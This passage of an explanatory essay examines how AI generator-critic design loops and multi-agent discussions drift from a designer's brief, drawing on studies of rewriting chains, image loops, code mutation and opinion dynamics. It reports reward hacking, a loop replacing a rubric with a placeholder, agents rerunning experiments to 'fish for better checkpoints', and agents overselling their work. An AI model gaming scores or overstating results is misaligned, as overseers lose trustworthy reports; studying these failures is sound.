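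The formula has no term for what the librarian wants. The other nine features are drift if the page should do only three things, but an improvement if visitors need them and the librarian forgot to ask. This pull towards more features doesn't require a critic, although a critic that keeps requesting additions can also make a page grow.

### Telephone games with text

Psychologists have long studied how stories change when people retell them in a chain, as in the game of telephone. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran such chains with language models and devised a way to estimate attractors from the results. The models they used are now old, but the method is still useful.

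Perez and colleagues started each chain with one of 20 texts by human writers. A model processed the text, a fresh copy of the model processed the result, and so on for 50 steps. Depending on the chain, the instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers ran every combination of text and instruction five times with each of six models. After each step, software measured the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was).

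They then fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0$$

If the slope $s$ is between −1 and 1, repeating the process makes the value converge to $I/(1-s)$. The attractor's position is defined as this value, and its strength as $1-s$. When $s = 0$, the starting value does not affect the outcome and the strength is 1. In the invented library example, a single round has $I = 3.6$ and $s = 0.7$, so the position is $3.6/0.3 = 12$ and the strength is 0.3. Over 50 rounds the slope would be $0.7^{50}$, or about 0.00000002, so the strength would be almost exactly 1.

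Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property, but this alone does not show that the texts converged. Strength measures how little a chain's ending depends on its beginning. A chain that scrambled its texts until the endings bore no relation to the beginnings would have a slope near zero, and hence a strength near 1, even if the endings were widely scattered. Showing convergence also requires checking the spread of the endings. Toxicity scores did converge, quickly bunching up near zero. With the two Llama 3 models, however, the texts split into two groups by how positive they were, which no single attractor position can describe.

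The most useful result for design is that the strength of attraction depended on the instruction. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Further experiments that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed also suggested that more freedom strengthens attraction. "Make the booking page better" gives a generator much more freedom than "move the phone number to the top and change nothing else", so on this evidence the page should lose traces of the librarian's starting point sooner under the first instruction.

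How a text ends up after repeated rewriting also depends on the model. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts over a chain of rewrites, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them. A team that swaps one model for another may therefore get different final artefacts from the same brief.

### When the facts go missing

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured whether a text stays true through repeated translation, which its length and tone can't show. They had models translate short English passages into another language and back, up to 100 times. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then split each version into separate claims and checked them against the original.

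In one chain that passed through Thai, the original news item reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had fallen onto a passing car. By the tenth round, the item reported a fine for a bus instead. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation and the story included an explosion. In the final version, the compensation went to a small car.

Each of these steps is a plausible misreading of the version before it. The model had no access to the original, so it could not detect that the driver had disappeared. A critique loop is safer in this respect because the critic can compare the artefact with the brief each time, but this protects only what the brief mentions. If the first draft of the library's page had the phone number in the right place and the fourth revision dropped it, nothing in the librarian's four-sentence brief would prompt the critic to ask for it.

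With Llama 3.1 8B and news articles, factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. In the most complicated chains, which passed through four languages and mixed two models, only about 5% of the claims were still correct after ten rounds. Adding a second model had no consistent effect. On the French route, a mixed chain did worse than either model alone, while on the Thai route it scored between the two.

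The percentages from Mohamed and colleagues don't carry over to building web pages, because they come from small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, and from translation through Thai. Their test of rephrasing in English is a closer match. Although the prompt required the models to keep the full meaning, factual accuracy declined steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. In the translation chains, a stricter prompt that forbade adding, omitting or modifying any detail reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

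### Pictures that become stock photographs

The most vivid evidence that different starting points lead to similar results comes from images. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two models in a loop. One generated a picture from a sentence, the other described the picture, and the first then generated a new picture from that description. They chose 100 starting sentences to be as different from one another as possible and ran each at seven randomness settings, which made 700 loops of 100 rounds each.

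One loop started with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal. The pictures moved from a man who looked like a politician in front of a newspaper, to people reading in a library, and then to the library itself, which grew steadily grander. The loop ended with a luxurious red room that had no connection to politics. Other loops ended in stormy lighthouses, cathedral interiors or city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 such groups and called the result "visual elevator music".

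The number 12 is uncertain. The sorting method will divide any collection into groups, and when Hintze and colleagues applied it to each randomness setting separately, it produced more groups than it did for all 700 loops together. Still, the repetition is easy to see in a sheet of 100 final pictures. The loops also ended in clusters of similar images in a further test with other models, which paired four picture generators with four describing models. The choice of describing model accounted for about 14% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, and the choice of picture generator for only 0.2%.

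That difference makes sense, because later steps can't recover anything the description omits. A similar loss can occur in web design when a critic turns a screenshot into a paragraph of comments and the generator works mainly from those comments. Most design loops also keep the code and the brief, so they should lose much less than these loops did.

A loop can leave even a strong attractor. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, some loops in runs of up to 1,000 rounds settled on one stock motif after about 100 rounds, then jumped to a different one several hundred rounds later.

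### Programs that keep the same skeleton

Code allows a more precise test, because software can check exactly whether two programs have the same structure. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to alter a small program 300 times in a row. The programs moved an agent around a grid and were written in a tiny language made for the purpose. The researchers accepted every valid change, good or bad, so only the model's tendencies directed the changes. They recorded each program's skeleton, which is its arrangement of loops and conditions without details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

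Across 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, the typical chain visited only about 10 skeletons in 300 steps. A conventional method that replaces random pieces of the program visited about 143, so the programming language allowed far more variety. In some chains, the model alternated between two programs for most of the run. Gurkan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models repeatedly rewrote code for readability. Large changes also gave way to near-repetition in that work, and some prompts led the models to cycle through the same few variants.

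The number of skeletons in a chain depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 skeletons per chain, while "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140. Models differed just as widely. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes stayed with one skeleton throughout, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on found as many as 225. Models always explored more with reasoning than without it, but Gurkan and colleagues ran each model and prompt only once in this comparison.

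This need not contradict the telephone games, where more freedom meant a stronger pull, because the two studies measured different things. Perez and colleagues tested whether a chain's start still predicts its end, while Gurkan and colleagues counted how many forms a chain visits. A generator that changes almost nothing stays close to its start and therefore visits few forms. A count of 1.7 is a failure for an inventor who wants new ideas, but the librarian, who wants the page to stay recognisable while the generator fixes the calendar, might be very happy with it.

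For the same reason, a low skeleton count doesn't prove that the model favours a particular program. Gurkan and colleagues showed that most chains stay within a small range of programs, but the counts don't show whether chains that start from very different programs end up in the same range. Their programs were also far simpler than a web page, and they examined only the programs' structure, not what the programs did.

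### Revisions that settle quickly

Repeated revision can also go well. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers for ten rounds. After each round they measured the size of the edit, $\Delta_t$, as the number of single-character changes divided by the length of the longer version. On average, the edits shrank along a simple curve:

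$$\Delta_t \approx Ae^{-kt} + c$$

At the model's default setting, $A$ was 0.0585, $k$ was 0.923 and $c$ was 0.007. On the fitted curve, the first revision changes about 6.5% of the text, the second 3% and the third 1.6%, before the changes level off at 0.7%. With the randomness set to zero, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average.

Wu and colleagues then had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare the original, the first revision and the tenth revision of ten of the abstracts. It chose the tenth revision every time and rated the meaning as preserved in all ten. Its scores for clarity, conciseness and style rose to the maximum, while its score for unnecessary change rose from 1.0 to 1.6 out of 5.

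This is evidence against the idea that a text must decay whenever a model rewrites it repeatedly. But much of the result is due to the prompt, which told GPT-5.5 in every round to preserve all claims, methods, results and numbers, to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal, and to avoid needless paraphrase. A model that follows those rules will stop editing almost by definition. The experiment had no comparison with a looser prompt, so it shows that GPT-5.5 can follow such rules for ten rounds on a short text, but not that revision settles without them. Requiring a critic to find something to improve in every round conflicts with these rules.

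Ten abstracts are also too few to rule out occasional harm. If one abstract in five had changed its meaning, a random sample of ten would contain no such case about 11% of the time. All ten came from the runs with zero randomness, which were the most stable, and no human expert checked them. A small sample and a model judge could miss sparse errors like those in DELEGATE-52.

Small edits can show when further rounds are pointless, but not whether the result is any good. In the invented library example, the page that starts with 3 features gains 2.7 in the first round, 1.9 in the second and 1.3 in the third. Each change is 0.7 times the one before, so the changes follow the same kind of exponential curve, with $k$ at about 0.36 and $c$ at zero. The edits shrink, but the page still fills up with nine features that the librarian may not want.

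Mohamed and colleagues observed the same gap between stability and fidelity in their translation chains. With randomness close to zero, factual accuracy dropped a little in the first two rounds and then held steady. From the third round on, comparing each version with the previous one would have shown almost no loss, because the lost facts were already missing from both.

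## How a critic's score replaces the designer's judgement

A generator that tends to add features will add them whether or not anything scores the result. A critic can cause drift separately, because its score $S$ influences which revisions are kept and often decides when the loop stops. If the critic on the library project rates photographs more highly than the librarian does, the page will end up with more photographs, even if the generator has no particular tendency to add them.

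### Optimisation without training

To optimise is to search for whatever makes some number as large as possible. When a company trains a model, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters until its outputs score better. A critique loop leaves the parameters alone and changes the artefact. In the simplest version, the program keeps a revision only if

$$S(x_{t+1}) > S(x_t)$$

and stops when the generator can't produce another revision that passes. The librarian's valuation $U$ plays no part in this rule. Many loops have no explicit rule of this kind, but the feedback works in much the same way. The critic asks for something, the generator supplies it, the score goes up, and the loop ends when the critic runs out of requests.

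This can happen even if neither model detects a gap between $S$ and $U$. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats training, choosing among several outputs and rewriting a prompt as versions of one process, since each can favour whatever the scorer overrates. By Wahi's definition, a step shows over-optimisation when the score rises while an independent assessment of the work falls.

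The library page makes this concrete. Suppose the first draft does everything the brief asks for, and in each round the generator proposes one extra feature, such as a map, a photo gallery or a chat window. After $k$ extra features, let

$$U = 4k - k^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad S = 10k - k^2$$

Both formulas subtract $k^2$ for clutter, a penalty that grows faster as the page fills up, but each feature is worth 4 points to the librarian and 10 to the critic.

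| Extra features | Critic's score $S$ | Change in $S$ | Librarian's valuation $U$ | Change in $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 | |
| 1 | 9 | +9 | 3 | +3 |
| 2 | 16 | +7 | 4 | +1 |
| 3 | 21 | +5 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 24 | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| 5 | 25 | +1 | −5 | −5 |
| 6 | 24 | −1 | −12 | −7 |

The loop accepts five features and rejects the sixth. The librarian would have liked the page best midway through the run, when it had two features, and likes the final page less than the first draft. The last accepted revision raises the critic's score by one point but lowers the librarian's valuation by five. Anyone who checked only the first two rounds would have seen the score and the valuation rise together, and might reasonably have trusted the critic for the remaining rounds.

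If the loop continued only while each round gained at least four points, it would stop at three features, where $U$ is still 3. But choosing that threshold requires knowing the curve for $U$, which is given in this example but which nobody running a real loop has.

An inaccurate critic doesn't always do harm. One that valued each feature at 5 points would still stop at two features, as the librarian would. Similarly, Wahi points out that a scorer that adds the same constant to every score still ranks every version correctly. The critic in the table does harm because its error, $S - U = 6k$, grows with each added feature, and the generator can keep adding them.

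### Errors that the loop collects

Critics also make random errors. These would tend to cancel out if the program only averaged the scores, but a loop that keeps high-scoring revisions also keeps the errors that raised their scores. Suppose the generator tries ten changes that make no difference to the librarian, and the critic wrongly adds a point for five of them and takes off a point for the other five. The loop keeps the five that gained a point, so the score rises by five although the page is no better.

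*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running loops that automatically revised prompts, mostly for reviewing legal and commercial documents. Wahi writes that such a loop optimizes toward the evaluator's errors instead of averaging them out.

In one prototype, the loop revised a rubric that told a model how to rate code from 1 to 5. The aim was to bring the model's ratings closer to a set of reference ratings, from which they differed by 0.96 points on average. The revising model replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The rating model then wrote prose with no ratings in it, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 for everything. Because the original ratings had been scattered among 4s and 5s, a constant 3 was closer to the reference, and the average error fell to 0.92. Every component had worked as specified, and the program promoted the empty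 rubric.

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi describes another production example. A revised prompt adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

Recent agents sometimes knowingly exploit chance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a model. Both struggled, then reran near-identical training runs so that random variation could make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A critic in a design loop can also give the same page different scores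 on different runs, which gives agents a similar opportunity.

### Essays that pleased the judge and not the readers

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which people rated every version that a critique loop produced, the comparison needed in the library example. The experiment used 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of GPT-3.5, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Another copy, the author, revised it. Five rounds gave six versions of each essay, including the original. Both copies used the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, vivid detail and the writer's voice. Pan and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in both roles.

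Three people rated each version against the same rubric. They all had a university background in the humanities or taught a humanities subject. No rater saw two versions from the same run, so nobody could reward an essay just for following the advice.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Once revisions began, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation, which are easier to agree about than a writer's voice. On the other three parts of the rubric, the human scores levelled off after one round or dropped in the last few.

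To test whether GPT-3.5 was a poor judge of essays or biased toward its own prose, Pan and colleagues added an "offline judge". This was the same model with the same rubric, but it was given one essay at a time, without the earlier conversation, and its scores had no effect on later revisions. GPT-3.5's scores stayed close to the human ones in this role, but became inflated when it took part in the revising.

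The researchers also varied how many previous rounds the judge and the author could see, giving each either one or three. When both saw the same number, even just one, there was a clear gap between the judge's scores and the human raters'. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Whether the two shared the same history therefore mattered more than how long it was, although the gap was wider when both saw three rounds than when both saw one.

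Pan and colleagues suspect that as the two copies of the model share more history, both misread the rubric in the same way, because the instructions that separate their roles become a smaller part of what each one reads. The results give some evidence against a simpler explanation, that a judge marks generously once it sees that the author has followed its advice. If that were the cause, a judge with three rounds of history would have marked generously however much the author saw, and it didn't. But each combination had only 23 essays, and a real difference can fail to reach significance in a sample that small. The result is a reason to try giving the critic a different history from the generator's, though not strong evidence that this would solve the problem.

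The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Its judge still gave the intermediate versions higher scores than the human raters did, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, although two models, both now old, aren't enough to establish a trend.

### Web pages with a model as the judge

Later experiments use stronger models and tasks much closer to the library's page, but they rely on automatic judges, so they show clearly what happens to $S$ but much less clearly what happens to $U$.

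*Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (Sansford, Law and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which one critic examines a screenshot of a web page, a second combines those comments with its own reading of the code, and the generator revises the page. A separate judge model scores the result out of ten. The requests came from real users of WebDev Arena, where people vote between pages built by different models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the generator and both critics, the average score rose from 7.58 to 7.96 after one cycle, 8.02 after two and 8.05 after three. About four fifths of the gain came in the first cycle.

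Before relying on the judge, Sansford and colleagues compared it with human votes on 200 pairs of pages. The judge agreed with the voters in 69.5% of cases, disagreed in 22% and called the rest a draw. This is useful evidence about ordinary pages, but it doesn't show how well the judge agrees with people about pages revised three times, which is where they stop agreeing in the library example.

The program also kept the highest-scoring version of each page, which raised the average score to 8.40. For Sonnet 4.5, that version was a revision in 86% of tasks. This is weaker evidence for revising than the steady rise in the average, because if all four versions were equally good and the scores differed only by chance, one of the three revisions would still score highest 75% of the time. The 8.40 is also inflated, because the same judge's scores were used both to pick the versions and to calculate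 the average.

The critic saw only one screenshot, so the generator's standing instructions were to make all content visible at once and to avoid pop-ups and anything that appears only when a visitor interacts with the page. A library booking page that shows an "Are you sure?" message after someone clicks "cancel" would break that rule, though most librarians would want the message.

The critics' instructions also put visible problems ahead of problems in the code. With a small, 14-billion-parameter generator, the judge's score for meeting the visible requirements rose by 16.8% over three cycles, while its score for code quality fell by 3.2%. With Sonnet 4.5 as the generator, both scores rose, so a critic with a narrow focus doesn't always make other parts of the design worse.

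More rounds eventually stop raising even the automatic judge's scores. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tested small browser games, a model without the paper's special training reached its best score, 75.2, after two of three rounds. Scores in *WebGen-Agent* (2025) levelled off once the system allowed between 14 and 20 iterations, but mainly because most websites were finished by then.

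A loop can also select for a critic's errors by generating many drafts and choosing the best-scoring one. If 1% of drafts contain something that fools the critic, a batch of 10 has about a 10% chance of including one, and a batch of 100 has a 63% chance. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that, on questions with checkable answers, selection without training turned up wrong answers that persuaded the judge. Training also produced such answers, and those persuaded judges from other model families too, so using a critic from another company may not fix the problem.

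When the judge there had to commit to its own answer before considering the candidate's, the rate at which it accepted wrong answers fell from 0.719 to 0.012. A booking page has no single correct design, but a critic could list what the page needs before looking at it. The list would still reflect the critic's idea of a booking page, and would reflect the librarian's only as far as the brief conveys it.

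### Anthropic's design loop

Anthropic's March 2026 account of its application builder also describes a smaller experiment with single web pages. Here a person looked at the intermediate versions. The generator built a page, and the critic opened it in a browser, moved around it, took screenshots and scored it on four criteria:

- Design quality: whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
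- Originality: whether the page shows deliberate choices, as opposed to templates and familiar signs of AI design such as purple gradients over white cards.
- Craft: whether the spacing, contrast and hierarchy of type are technically sound.
- Functionality: whether people can understand the page, find the main actions and complete their tasks.

The engineer gave extra weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on craft and functionality but tended to produce bland pages. This suited the engineer's purpose, but the librarian, who wants large type and a page that opens on an old phone, would probably give more weight to craft and functionality.

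Each run lasted 5 to 15 rounds and could take up to four hours. After every evaluation, the generator had to either refine its current direction or switch to a completely different look. Scores generally rose and then levelled off. Later versions tended to be better as a whole, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle of a run. The pages also tended to become more complex, as the generator responded to the critic's comments with more ambitious solutions.

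The library example predicts that when a critic overvalues additions, designs will grow more complex and a middle version will be the favourite. The similarity to Anthropic's account is suggestive, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the engineer preferred a middle version or how the critic scored the preferred versions. The engineer may have liked an earlier page for reasons unrelated to its complexity.

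The wording of the criteria affected the designs in a way the engineer had not fully anticipated. The criteria included phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality", which described a style as well as a standard, and the pages began to converge on a particular look. The generator had also received the criteria, so even its first drafts improved, before the critic had given any feedback. In a setup like this, the rubric becomes part of the working brief $b_t$. If the library's rubric praised "professional" pages, the first draft might already look like a software company's website.

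This is one practitioner's report, not a controlled trial. The same engineer wrote the criteria, calibrated the critic to their own taste with scored examples, and judged the results. The engineer's preference for middle versions is more interesting because of that calibration, since a critic less closely calibrated to the designer's taste would probably disagree with the designer more often.

### The museum page

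In one of these runs, the generator had produced a clean, dark landing page for a Dutch art museum by the ninth round, much as the engineer expected. The tenth version was a 3D room with a checkered floor and paintings on the walls, where visitors moved between galleries through doorways instead of scrolling.

The engineer welcomed the change, so it wasn't drift. But no real museum had to use the result. A museum might mainly want visitors to find the opening hours and buy a ticket on their phones, and having to walk through a virtual building could make both harder. For that museum's designer, the tenth version would be worse than the ninth, and it would become drift if the loop then spent several more rounds improving the lighting and the doorways.

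The designer can't use the critic's score to distinguish these cases, because it gave extra weight to originality, and a bold departure would tend to score well whichever designer had asked for the page. It is more useful to check whether a visitor can still do everything the ninth version allowed. If so, the remaining question is one of taste, which only the designer can answer. The designer can safely try the bold version by saving version nine first, which takes almost no effort.

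### Leniency towards a model's own work

A critic's errors may also favour work produced by language models. Anthropic's engineer found that agents asked to evaluate their own work confidently praised it even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Moving the evaluation to a separate agent didn't by itself remove the leniency, because the critic was still a language model and tended to rate language models' output generously.

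Pan and colleagues cite earlier research in which models ranking answers favoured model-written answers over human-written ones more than human evaluators did. Agents can also oversell their work in writing. In Epoch's experiment on training methods, Owen and Bye found that both agents described their mechanisms in detail, though the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on. A critic that relied on such a write-up might score the work too highly.

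Leniency would matter less if the models' work were as good as people's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an earlier round of these tests, which included a design task that resembles the overloaded booking page. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic. It made a chart with too much information to communicate well, while a human designer made a simple one. A critic that preferred the crowded chart would push each revision further from what Epoch wanted. The problem may hardly arise on routine charts. Fable 5.1 usually got a basic charting task right at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the tests.

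A critic's bias towards model-written work could matter more when the designer edits the design directly, since most critique loops contain no human version for the critic to reject. If the librarian deletes the banner by hand, a critic that favours the model's style may list the missing banner as a fault in the next round. This bias can't fully explain inflated scores, because GPT-3.5 scored its own revisions about as people did when it rated single essays without the conversation.

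### What a separate critic catches

Generators revise poorly without a critic, so removing it may not improve the designs. When Sansford and colleagues told the 14-billion-parameter generator to refine its page with no feedback, the score rose by 1.5%, compared with 6.2% after one cycle with the critics. The same automatic judge produced both figures, so they may share its biases, but the difference fits what Anthropic's engineer saw when using the finished applications.

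In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews of academic papers with reviews by well-paid human experts, and the AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. Former journal editors who compared the reviews without knowing which were which preferred the AI ones in the large majority of cases, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. This is strong evidence that a model can write a useful critique of a draft. It is weaker evidence that critique works well in a loop, because a researcher can ignore a bad suggestion, while a generator may be instructed to address every comment for ten rounds.

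Criticism helps most clearly when it finds faults that the designer would also count as faults. In Anthropic's music program, a later round of criticism found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound from the microphone. Users also couldn't split a clip or change its length by dragging its edge. Anyone who asked for a music program would want the record button to work, so on this point raising $S$ also raises $U$.

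The critic was less reliable in early runs. It identified real problems, then argued that they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Over several rounds, the engineer read the critic's logs for judgements they disagreed with and adjusted its instructions. The engineer found this much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Even after these changes, the critic missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

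The critic's value also depended on the generator. With Claude Opus 4.5, the critic caught meaningful problems throughout a build. The newer Opus 4.6 could do more of the work reliably alone, and the critic was an unnecessary expense for those parts. It still helped with parts at the limit of the generator's abilities, such as the broken recording function. It helped less with the music, because Claude can't hear.

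## How agents move one another during discussion

When a loop has several critics, each one reads the others' comments before commenting again. On the library project, the critic that first objected to smaller type accepts it a round later. The page and the brief have not changed, but that critic has now read the other critic's argument.

An agent may change its position because the other agents disagree with it, which researchers call conformity, or because it finds an argument persuasive, whether or not the argument is sound. Needless criticism can also change a design, as when an agent told to improve a draft suggests changing something that was fine and the others go along with it.

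### Three critics and the size of the type

A simple model from the study of human groups shows how far one agent can move the others. Let 0 stand for the large type in the brief and 1 for the small print of a railway timetable. Two critics hold position 0 and the third holds 0.6. In each round, every critic moves to the average of all three positions:

$$\frac{0 + 0 + 0.6}{3} = 0.2$$

After one round, the agents all hold 0.2. Since they now agree, further rounds change nothing, and the type stays a fifth of the way towards timetable print.

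Morris DeGroot published the general version in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). Agent $i$ gives agent $j$ a weight $w_{ij}$, the weights add up to 1, and the agent's next position is

$$p_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,p_j(t)$$

In this formula, the brief affects the outcome only through the critics' starting positions, so nothing pulls the critics back to the brief once they have moved away from it.

Suppose instead that each critic gives half its weight to the group average and half to the brief. The displacement then halves every round. In a third arrangement, two critics keep these weights, but the third critic replaces the brief with its role's standing preference for fitting as much as possible on the screen. That preference is at 0.6.

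| Arrangement | Positions after one round | Positions after three rounds | Group average after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averaging | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Half of each critic's weight on the brief | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.025 |
| One critic gives that half to its own preference | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.2 |

One critic's preference is enough to stop the group from returning to the brief. The third arrangement is also what Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's *Social Influence and Opinions* (1990) predicts for agents that never quite give up their starting positions:

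$$p_i(t+1) = \lambda \sum_j w_{ij}\,p_j(t) + (1-\lambda)\,p_i(0)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of weight that goes to the group, which is 0.5 in the table. If $\lambda$ were 0.8, the critics would end closer together, at 0.16, 0.16 and 0.28, but their average would still be 0.2.

### How well the model fits language models

These formulas fit the results of some tests well. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), groups of agents talked for 20 rounds, and most closely followed one or both formulas. On average, the agents gave more than 80% of their weight to the group. If the library's critics gave 80% to the group and 20% to the brief, the displacement would halve in about three rounds. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) found that the Friedkin–Johnsen formula closely matched ten rounds of discussion, and that a version fitted to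 the early rounds partly predicted the later ones.

Models of opinion formation are less reliable at predicting where a group ends up. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The agents' disagreements shrank at about the speed that DeGroot's model predicts. But the model correctly predicted whether the final opinion would be for, neutral or against in only 32% of cases, no better than guessing. Groups that started in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it, while groups discussing veganism tended to move in favour of it.

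Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, explain most of this mismatch by adding a pull towards a fixed opinion $b$ that all the agents share:

$$p_i(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{avg}} \sum_j w_{ij}\,p_j(t) + \lambda_0\,p_i(0) + \lambda_b\,b$$

The three weights $\lambda_{\text{avg}}$, $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_b$ add up to 1. In discussions among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control, the extra term cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. The pull had a weight between 0.17 and 0.37. The agents' starting opinions never had a weight above 0.04, although the prompts kept reminding the agents of them.

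This is the same attractor formula, applied to opinions instead of the number of features on a page. Suppose the critics' underlying model pulls their opinions on type size towards 0.6 with a weight of 0.3, and the group average has the remaining weight of 0.7. Three critics who all start at 0 would then reach 0.18 after one round, 0.39 after three and 0.58 after ten. They would move towards smaller type without anyone proposing it, and an observer would see no disagreement. The pull is probably weaker for type size than for vaccines, where training gives models a definite view. Probine and colleagues also warn that their extra term may partly reflect the prompts and the way they measured opinions.

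The right formula seems to depend on the language model. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms, and gave each agent a hidden anchor, much like Probine and colleagues' $b$. The anchor improved predictions of new discussions for Llama 3.1 70B but made them much worse for gpt-oss-20b, which plain averaging described better. In some runs, confidence in the correct disease rose above every agent's starting level. Neither classical model can produce such a rise, so a pull from outside the discussion can also be useful.

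Individual exchanges also break the averaging rule. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) gave small models a chat history in which they had stated their confidence in a claim, such as 20%, then showed them another agent's figure, such as 80%, and asked them to answer again. Across eight models, the new answer fell outside the range between the two figures in 22% to 68% of exchanges. Models also change their answers when no other agent is involved, which explains part of this result, but 4% to 38% of answers fell outside the range even after accounting for these changes. Some answers moved away from the other agent's figure.

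Dhayalkar also ran real groups of 12 agents. After discussing false claims, agents running Gemma 3 4B had an average confidence of 0.79 that the claims were true, compared with 0.14 for agents running Llama 3.1 8B. Changing who talked to whom changed the result for any one model by at most 0.11, while changing the model changed it by up to 0.82. These models are very small by current standards, so the exact values may not apply to a modern design team. Still, the comparison suggests it is worth testing how a particular model behaves in a group before spending much effort on who should talk to whom.

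An agent's message may stop influencing other agents once it is removed from their context. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) found that agents affected one another only through the text in the current prompt and that no belief built up from round to round. Deleting the argument for smaller type from the context should therefore stop it from influencing the critics, unless the generator has already changed the page.

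### Debates that get worse

Opinions on vaccines can't be checked against reference answers, so these experiments can't show whether discussion improves or damages the work. Becker and colleagues studied problem drift on ten tasks that do have reference answers. For each question, Llama 3.1 70B generated three expert personas, such as a professional translator or a statistician. The agents then debated for seven turns, each posting one message per turn. Their instructions were to improve the current solution or say that they agreed with it. They could see only the previous turn and the current solution.

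Becker and colleagues had agents decide either by voting on the proposed solutions at the end of each turn or by consensus, with each agent directly editing a shared draft. Consensus is closer to a design loop, but the main results come from Llama 3.1 70B with voting. In 99% of cases the agents first agreed within two turns, so most of each debate came after that first agreement.

Becker and colleagues define FOCUS as the change in the task score from one turn to the next. A debate has drifted if the sum of these changes falls below zero at any point, and has recovered if the sum later returns to zero or higher.

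| Task | Ended better than after turn 1 | Ended worse | Recovered, among debates that drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing a sentence | 26.5% | 69.5% | 19.8% |
| Summarising a news article | 37.9% | 54.1% | 19.0% |
| Translating a sentence | 13.2% | 69.9% | 8.5% |
| Questions that need several steps of reasoning | 3.7% | 5.8% | 18.5% |
| Filling a blank in a sentence | 6.8% | 8.6% | 39.4% |
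| Algebra problems | 3.8% | 4.7% | 39.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.1% | 8.7% | 23.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 4.0% | 8.7% | 25.9% |
| Moral judgements | 5.7% | 8.2% | 45.4% |
| Following detailed instructions | 6.1% | 11.8% | 44.7% |

More debates drifted at some point than ended worse. The share that drifted at some point was 89% for paraphrases, 76% for translations, 75% for summaries, 21% for following instructions, and between 7% and 16% for the other six tasks.

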